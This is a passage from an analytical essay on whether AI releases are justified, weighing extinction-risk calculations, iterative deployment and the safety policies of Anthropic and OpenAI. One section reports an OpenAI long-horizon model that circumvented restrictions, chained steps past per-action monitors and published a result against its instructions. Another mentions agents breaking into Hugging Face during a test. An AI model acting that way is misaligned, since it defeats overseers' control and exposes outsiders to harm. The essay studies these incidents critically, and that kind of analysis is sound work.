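If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

"Now or never" is an artificial choice, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which research shrinks it. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are

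E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. These are the delays that give the highest total:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
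| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Rearranging his solution shows that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone following the formula would launch once the chance of killing everybody had fallen to about 19%.

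The 19% is so high largely because the formula assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year. The actual rate, at 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people, is less than 0.8% a year. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most deaths would come towards the end of that time, so far fewer people would die during a short wait than the formula assumes. With the actual death rate, the risk below which a short further wait isn't worthwhile drops from 19% to about 6%. On Bostrom's own terms, a 10% risk would therefore justify at least some delay.

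He also calculates that if people care 3% less about each further year in the future, and safety research is making no progress, a 50% risk changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In one example, if the risk at that stage is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and pausing before its full release.

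### Wealth against extinction

Most developers promise prosperity more confidently than they promise 1,400 years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk extra wealth could justify. In his simplest model, running an advanced AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly extinction risk. It is best to keep going until

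value of a year of life = g / δ

where the left side is in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since economists put a year of life at around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each further dollar does less for them, so the value of a year of life rises until it reaches g/δ and they should stop.

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so the stopping point, the ratio of the two, is 10. How soon people reach it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer.

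| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the extinction risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so the best choice is to switch the AI off immediately for every row of the table.

His second model has a one-off risk at the moment when people adopt the AI. For γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9%. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%, because the benefit anyone can get from money is bounded. But if the AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as the one at risk, and they don't lose value the way extra money does.

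Under the more cautious of these assumptions, a developer who defends a release by its contribution to economic growth can justify at most a few percent risk of catastrophe. To justify a risk of 20% or 30%, the developer has to argue that AI will make people live much longer.

Both calculations add up expected years of life and ignore how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom's first formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certainty that 97% of people die while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Either gives an average of 42 expected years per person, compared with 40 for doing nothing, so the formula favours both over doing nothing, though hardly anyone would agree to the second. Jones notes a related problem with his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their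 view could lead to lower limits.

### The taxi and the bomb test

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, starts with a smaller gamble. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, and a bridge ahead has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and you would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025.

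He admits the taxi and AI cases differ. Nobody knows the probability for GPT-5, the benefits are far greater than five minutes, and the possible loss is 8 billion lives instead of four. The driver also asks his passengers first. He thinks these differences, on balance, make the AI case worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper. The world's survival doesn't refute him, because a taxi that jumps a bridge at a 1% risk also lands safely 99 times in 100.

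Häggström's historical parallel is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some of the physicists had wondered whether it would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed". The people in charge went ahead with both the test and the release.

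The parallel between the nuclear test and the release of AI systems is loose. The physicists' report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence is poor evidence of how sure they were at the time of the test. Whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the air is also a fixed fact of physics, which good calculations could settle in advance. GPT-4 and its successors have different abilities, so an answer for one may not hold for the next, which if anything makes the AI case harder.

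He also tries to put a number on acceptable risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The total is large only because everyone on Earth bears the risk at once. Each person's risk is one in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable if it were a yearly risk of an ordinary accident.

A defender could answer with Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 8,000 every 68 minutes. If a release brought the end of death from disease and old age closer by that much time, it would save about as many of the people now alive as it put at risk. This argument applies only if the release does bring that end closer, which is a strong assumption for a better email assistant.

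### Risk adds up over many releases

Suppose everyone agreed that 2% was an acceptable risk for GPT-5. Häggström points out that the same reasoning would then apply to GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release has probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

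If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% after 10 releases, 51% after 35, and 87% after 100. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, the risk per release would have to stay below about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

The formula overstates the total risk if the releases share a single underlying risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that today's training methods always produce a murderous system and a 98% chance that they never do. The first release then carries the whole 2%, and the next 34 add nothing. The true total is probably somewhere between 2% and the formula's figure. We have survived past releases, but this is only weak evidence that training works, because those systems weren't capable enough to take over the world even if they had tried.

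Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in a single bargain, where humanity takes the risk once and gets all the answers. He did not propose accepting that risk for each release. The fair way to use his number is therefore as a limit on the combined risk from every release by every developer. That requires someone to track the total, which a developer deciding only about its own next system isn't doing.

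### Tiny probabilities and people not yet born

Häggström does not treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss leads to strange conclusions, as critics of Pascal's wager have long complained. Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Crossing the street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in world war, but that is no reason to stay at home. Häggström wouldn't object to GPT-5's release if its chance of ending civilisation were 1 in 10³⁰.

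This worry is reasonable for a risk of one in a million, but it gives little help to someone defending a risk of 2% or 10%. Those are ordinary probabilities, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The worry also applies to vast gains. In Jones's model, a person with γ = 1 would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth, a result Jones finds unappealing.

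Counting future generations raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion, based on an older estimate by Bostrom, cited by Häggström, that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Häggström now considers this step unnecessary, because the possible death of everyone alive is reason enough to stop.

Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out future people, which is more contentious. In the comments on an online copy, one reader objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality, and we might not be here if they had. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim this standpoint is the right one, only that it may be part of a better one, and that governments in practice give little weight to people not yet conceived. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calls this kind of disclaimer a "deniability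 clause". He adds that many living people, himself included, care what happens after they die, so a calculation that ignores the future also ignores their wishes.

Jones finds that giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI would do for them. For γ = 2 and infinite wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91% figure depends on his model's assumption that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in another century or two, future people would lose much less without AI, and most of the argument for accepting a 91% risk would disappear.

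### Whether waiting would make AI safer

The results in Bostrom's table depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Häggström is appalled that the calculation sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the table, this happens only when research makes no progress, so the risk would still be 95% in a hundred years, after everyone now alive had died. The answer is consistent, but the situation is rather unlikely. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the optimal wait from the same starting risk is 15 years.

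Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research and delay. Houlden's extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), adds the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code. With the error corrected, pausing is the better choice in some cases where the original results had not shown this.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, some more convincing than others. Work might move to secret projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends and people have had no practice with the stages in between. A temporary halt might become permanent. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also notes that people would disagree about the right launch date even if they agreed on the risks, because those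 who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait.

That is a fair point against assuming that caution harms no one. A healthy 30-year-old who asks for another decade of research is asking some 80-year-olds to give up their only chance at a much longer life. But the argument is about what people would want, and Häggström doubts that many of them would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population rather than from everyone, since giving each person a veto would amount to a ban.

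### Odds that nobody knows

Jones uses two values for the yearly extinction risk, both of which he calls "completely made up". At 1%, humanity might run the AI for 40 years, whereas at 2% it should stop today. Published guesses about the total risk are much further apart. In 2023, Aaronson put it at about 2% and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. Häggström thinks it is well into double digits. Jones's limits of 4.9% and 29% fall close to the two ends of this range, so one can find an expert estimate to support almost any conclusion.

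Häggström would require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He doubts that they can, partly because no finite set of tests can cover every situation that may arise once people use a model. Defenders of the acceptable-risk argument can reply that such a rule has victims too, as Aaronson believes the campaign against nuclear power did. But the number of deaths a delay would cause is also a guess, because it depends on how much sooner the release would bring the cures. Developers can at least be asked to estimate that.

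Most published figures also describe the whole course of AI development, whereas premise 2 is about a particular release, so the harm and the benefit must both come from that release. A developer can't weigh the small extra risk from one chatbot against the 1,400 years that superintelligence might bring. Counting only people now alive, a release with a 2% chance of killing everyone would cause an expected 160 million deaths. About that many people die worldwide every two years and seven months, so the release would have to bring the end of ordinary death forward by at least that long to offset those deaths.

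## The argument that release is how failures get found and fixed

RAND's case for early driverless cars depended on the cars improving as they drove, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. The argument for release relies on the same idea in premise 3, which is that people will notice the remaining failures and correct them before they grow. If that is right, a developer that holds a system back also loses knowledge it needs to make the next one safer.

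### Learning from the current system

The best-known version of this argument is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, which holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive in one sudden jump. Experience with weak systems would then teach developers little about the strong one, so they could only practise for it by treating weak systems with great caution. OpenAI now thinks AGI will be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Each system's problems should then resemble the last one's, so developers can learn to handle them while they are still small.

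OpenAI adds that some of a new technology's disruptive effects are "inseparable from progress", while others are manageable or perhaps unavoidable. This is a separate argument. If a harm can't be separated from progress, experience after release won't remove it, and the developer has to show that the benefits are worth it, which is premise 2. OpenAI wants societies to decide such trade-offs democratically, but it doesn't sort particular failures into these groups, and prompt injection could go in any of them.

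OpenAI's experience with its first commercial language models supports the main argument. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews nearly two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political propaganda and malicious software, but many of the hundreds of misuse attempts it stopped were of kinds it hadn't foreseen or had thought would be rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also limited the length of the model's output, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. A small trial showed that the limit made little difference to rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. This would have been hard to discover in a laboratory test, because it depended on what people wanted to do with the model.

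### Trial without error

In *Trial Without Error*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) made the general case in a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. Nobody can give that guarantee, so the demand rules out everything new, and he thought it would have ruled out the steam engine. He also thought it would make people less safe over time, because with fewer trials they would have fewer mistakes to learn from and would leave more faults uncorrected.

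Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harms, with resilience, the capacity to recover from them. Far more harms are possible than have occurred, so a society that tries to prevent them all may use up the resources it needs to recover from a harm it failed to prevent. He wanted people to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they come. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, he again accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, though he thought that learning from error usually works better.

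He also relied on variety. He did not want to ban nuclear power, but he would have wanted to limit it if it had looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with many sources of energy can survive the failure of one. AI has less variety, because a few models now underlie many products.

A year later, David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought one of the worst problems with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that stay cheap to correct.

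His dilemma only partly supports premise 3. Using a system produces knowledge about it, but also makes it harder to withdraw, because companies build their work around it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the conflict between knowledge and control is milder for some risks, including those whose causes people understand even though the technology is new. Prompt injection is hard to classify this way, because researchers understand roughly why it happens but still can't reliably prevent it.

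Regulators can combine anticipation with trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked whether the United States had avoided disaster with toxic chemicals and nuclear power by luck or through deliberate effort. Genetic engineering is a good example of deliberate effort. American guidelines issued in 1976 banned some experiments and confined others to secure laboratories. The authorities relaxed the rules as results came in and the feared harms did not appear.

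### When trial and error works

For AI failures to be easy to correct after release, they must be visible, and the losses must be small and reversible. Developers must also learn from them before the next system arrives, and the lessons must apply to that system. A cook who oversalts a soup, for example, tastes the mistake at once, loses one dinner, and can use less salt in the same recipe the next day.

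Visibility matters more than it may seem. Suppose attackers discover a new way to hijack the agent from the hotel example and succeed r times a day. The developer hears about a share v of these hijacks, and needs T days after the first report to make a repair. On average,

wait for the first report = 1 / (r × v)

hijacks before the repair = 1 / v + r × T

The table uses invented figures: one hijack a day if everyone has the agent, one every 100 days if 1% of users have it, and ten days for a repair.

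| Who has the agent | Hijacks the developer hears about | Wait for the first report | Hijacks before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 50 | 50 days | 60 |
| Everyone | All | 1 day | 11 |
| 1% of users | 1 in 50 | About 14 years | 50 |
| 1% of users | All | 100 days | 1 |

A wider release brings the first report sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of victims before that report. Only closer monitoring does that, and a developer can monitor a small group much more closely than the whole public. However, a small trial may take months to reveal a rare failure, and attackers may ignore an agent that hardly anyone uses.

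Developers may hear about only a small share of agents' failures, because these failures are hard to count. OpenAI said in 2022 that its attempts to measure its models' social impact often "raised more questions than answers".

Whether losses are reversible depends partly on how the developer releases the system. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has published for anyone to copy. Even a developer that keeps control of the model can't undo the theft of information from an email. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points to another lasting effect. ChatGPT's release set off a huge increase in spending on AI, which switching ChatGPT off would not have reversed.

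Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. OpenAI partly accepts this. It expects that a future model's risks may be unacceptable "even relative to benefits". It might then test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model helps make. So by OpenAI's own account, premise 3 doesn't justify releasing every system.

Finding a failure early also doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it in time. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, and developers have released many generations of models since without a reliable fix. OpenAI warned in the same year that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, at the cost of immediate profit. A developer under commercial pressure may therefore be unwilling to take the extra time that more powerful systems need.

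OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems very often and changes little each time, but he doubted that this described OpenAI. Mowshowitz lists five OpenAI releases that felt to him like jumps, from GPT-3 to the Deep Research agent. He expects the jumps that matter most to come later, when a new ability may both defeat existing safeguards and make their failure more dangerous.

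### A long-running model in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI met this problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, where earlier models usually gave up, and during limited, monitored use inside the company it sometimes got around the restriction. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behavior. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, so they could allow a series of harmless-looking steps that together did something nobody would have approved.

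OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can stop the work. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones minor. It then restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that there had been no serious circumvention since.

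The episode is good evidence that use can reveal what tests miss. OpenAI also found that models that did better on tests built from real incidents behaved more safely in use. But the lessons from earlier models hadn't carried over, which is why the old tests and controls failed. Some failures also couldn't be fully undone. In one case the model published a research result outside the company, against its instructions. Staff quickly withdrew it, but other researchers had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it. This did little harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

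OpenAI gave no figures for how many actions the safeguards caught, and it noted that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. In another case, the model described how it was avoiding a check, both to the user and in its written reasoning. A model that hid its intentions would have been harder to catch. The unauthorised publication happened during an internal evaluation, so longer and more realistic tests might find some of these failures without ordinary use.

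Nothing in this account required a public release. The trial was small, staff were watching, and OpenAI could stop it, so it is much better support for careful internal trials than for a launch like GPT-6 Astra's. A defender of public release can reply that employees are a poor sample, because they don't plant hostile text on web pages for their colleagues' agents to read and may not think of selling dubious medicines. That is a good reason to include willing outsiders, a few hundred at first, under the same monitoring. Even the finding about text length came from a pilot with a few customers.

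Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models with proper precautions, but he thinks developers can responsibly take more risks in closed trials because they have better options if something goes wrong. A closed trial can still harm outsiders, as OpenAI discovered that same July when agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

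Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and an author of its 2022 report, objected to the 2025 statement's account of GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In the statement, the company attributes that caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Nolan reports that Brundage replied that "none of it" rested on that belief. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so in his view the release already followed the policy the company now presents as new.

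OpenAI's writing from 2019 supports him. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI reported on research into how convincing people found synthetic text, and on its conversations with more than five groups that had replicated the model. When it published the largest version that November, OpenAI called the process a "test case" of a full staged release. The company also appears to have softened the disputed passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which OpenAI called such caution "disproportionate", but the word is now "outsized".

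Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. He thought the passage encouraged OpenAI to treat concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Combined with premise 3, that rule would be circular, because developers who discover new failures mainly through release will rarely have overwhelming evidence of a new danger beforehand. The rule would therefore nearly always favour release. OpenAI didn't state such a rule, and Brundage was criticising the passage for leaning towards one. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise.

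Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, has drawn a lesson more favourable to OpenAI's present view. In remarks quoted by Willison, he warned that the scale and severity of future harms are hard to predict, and called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify policy today. But he was mainly worried about giving governments powers that they would never give back, whereas OpenAI could end its delay whenever it liked, and did so after nine months.

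### Conditions for an experiment on society

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is always partly an experiment, because people can't know all its effects before society uses it. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts the principles of medical research ethics into 16 conditions meant to make such an experiment responsible.

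| Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to gain the knowledge; monitoring; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, without lock-in; no damage to society's resilience |
| Doing good | Reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibility for running and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting people's choices | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; influence for subjects over the experiment; freedom to withdraw |
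| Justice | Protection for vulnerable subjects; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

OpenAI's early trials of GPT-3 met several of the conditions for avoiding harm, since the company started with few users, monitored them and could cut off access. A public release of an agent with a known prompt injection problem meets them less well. The developer already knows about the failure, so it can't justify the release as a way to discover it. At most, it might learn how often attackers exploit the problem and which fixes work, and it would have to explain why a smaller trial couldn't show the same. Freedom to withdraw is also incomplete, because users can stop using the agent but their friends can't remove their own messages from the users' mailboxes.

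Who evaluates the experiment matters too. One objection in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) is that the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own mitigations sufficient. OpenAI did much the same with its long-running model when it designed the replay, graded the remaining failures and decided to restore access. That may be reasonable for a trial among its own staff, but van de Poel's conditions would require a democratically legitimate body to approve an experiment on the public.

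### Could repairs make the eventual failure worse?

Premise 3 assumes that fixing small failures makes people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it may do the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so whoever gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

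1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It seems to follow that nobody should provide safety measures for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's capacity for damage doubles every year. A measure that delays the first failure from year two to year five would then make that failure eight times as destructive. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They don't object to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't grow more dangerous.

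Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped safety keep pace with danger, safety would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would do more damage.

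Others accept that failures will happen but want to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. The philosophers reply that widespread damage is even harder to undo than to prevent, and that some losses are permanent. They make an exception for measures that resemble handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but also let her catch herself as she falls.

Another reply is that the argument considers only the first failure. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but doubt that AI is similar, because an AI catastrophe isn't certain and a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

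This exposes a weakness in their argument. If the climber breaks an ankle, recovers and climbs again, refusing her chalk has only added an injury. The refusal helps her only if the first fall persuades her to stop or to climb differently. Their case against safety measures therefore depends on people learning from small failures, just as premise 3 does. The philosophers respond to the question of learning by saying that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but that assumes the climber learned nothing useful from her earlier falls. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing.

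*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein, takes up that possibility with a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper suggests "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to win a ban on dangerous research. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them.

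Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, clearly caused by AI, and not preventable by a simple change to the system. The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model were small, and the company responded by improving its safeguards and restoring access. This was trial and error working well if those safeguards also work on stronger models, but otherwise the repairs may have only appeared to fix the problem. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". In its account of the episode, OpenAI describes a pause and a repair but doesn't specify what result would have kept the model switched off.

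## The argument that other developers will go ahead anyway

OpenAI paused its long-running model, repaired the safeguards and restored access. If the repairs had failed, the company would have had to ask whether leaving the model off would make anyone safer while rivals built similar ones. According to premise 4, it wouldn't, because other developers will go ahead anyway and the total risk will stay about the same. A developer can use this argument even if it believes AI development as a whole is too dangerous, since the argument concerns only the risk added by its own release.

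Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has added this argument to its safety policy. It keeps the earlier versions online, so readers can easily see what changed.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment concerned absolute risk, so it mostly didn't depend on what other developers did.

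A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how this exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

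Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, made the exception the main idea and dropped the implied promise to pause alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same explanation, that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

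There were other reasons for the change besides competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some safeguards were also impossible for any one company to achieve alone. RAND calls its strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

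The current policy lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. One threshold is reached when a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that these teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require protecting the model's weights from very capable thieves. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. The difference between the plan and the recommendation is roughly the risk that premise 4 has to justify.

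### What Anthropic means by marginal risk

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This comparison is a problem because a small share of a very large risk can still be large. Calling the other risks unavoidable is also a problem, because it treats them as fixed even though rivals may be reasoning about Anthropic in the same way.

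The policy does make the argument harder to use quietly. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what others already pose. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must also cover:

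- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building stronger ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The Trust is a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

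Anthropic still decides for itself whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. Using the argument doesn't trigger an outside review. The policy requires one only when a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Anthropic also doesn't have to estimate how far the total risk would fall if it held the model back, the figure premise 4 depends on.

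### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also promised to be more careful if its competitors are, or if it is far enough ahead of them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
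| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can argue this strongly | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic would consider it met if a model could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of AI itself.

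Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are level and careful, but a fourth rival is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise requires it to delay. Premise 4 describes this situation, which seems likely. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and an April 2026 revision made clear that it remains free to do so.

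Williams and Freund explain the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if other developers didn't match them. It now begins with weaker commitments about future safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has not weakened any safeguard already in place.

OpenAI's policy still resembles Anthropic's older one. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. But if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than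 the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause therefore depends on what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of what rivals might do. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is also the right test for premise 4, although nobody outside the company can check how it would apply the word "meaningfully". Staying safer than the rival is a much weaker condition, because the rival is by definition careless. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

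### Five developers

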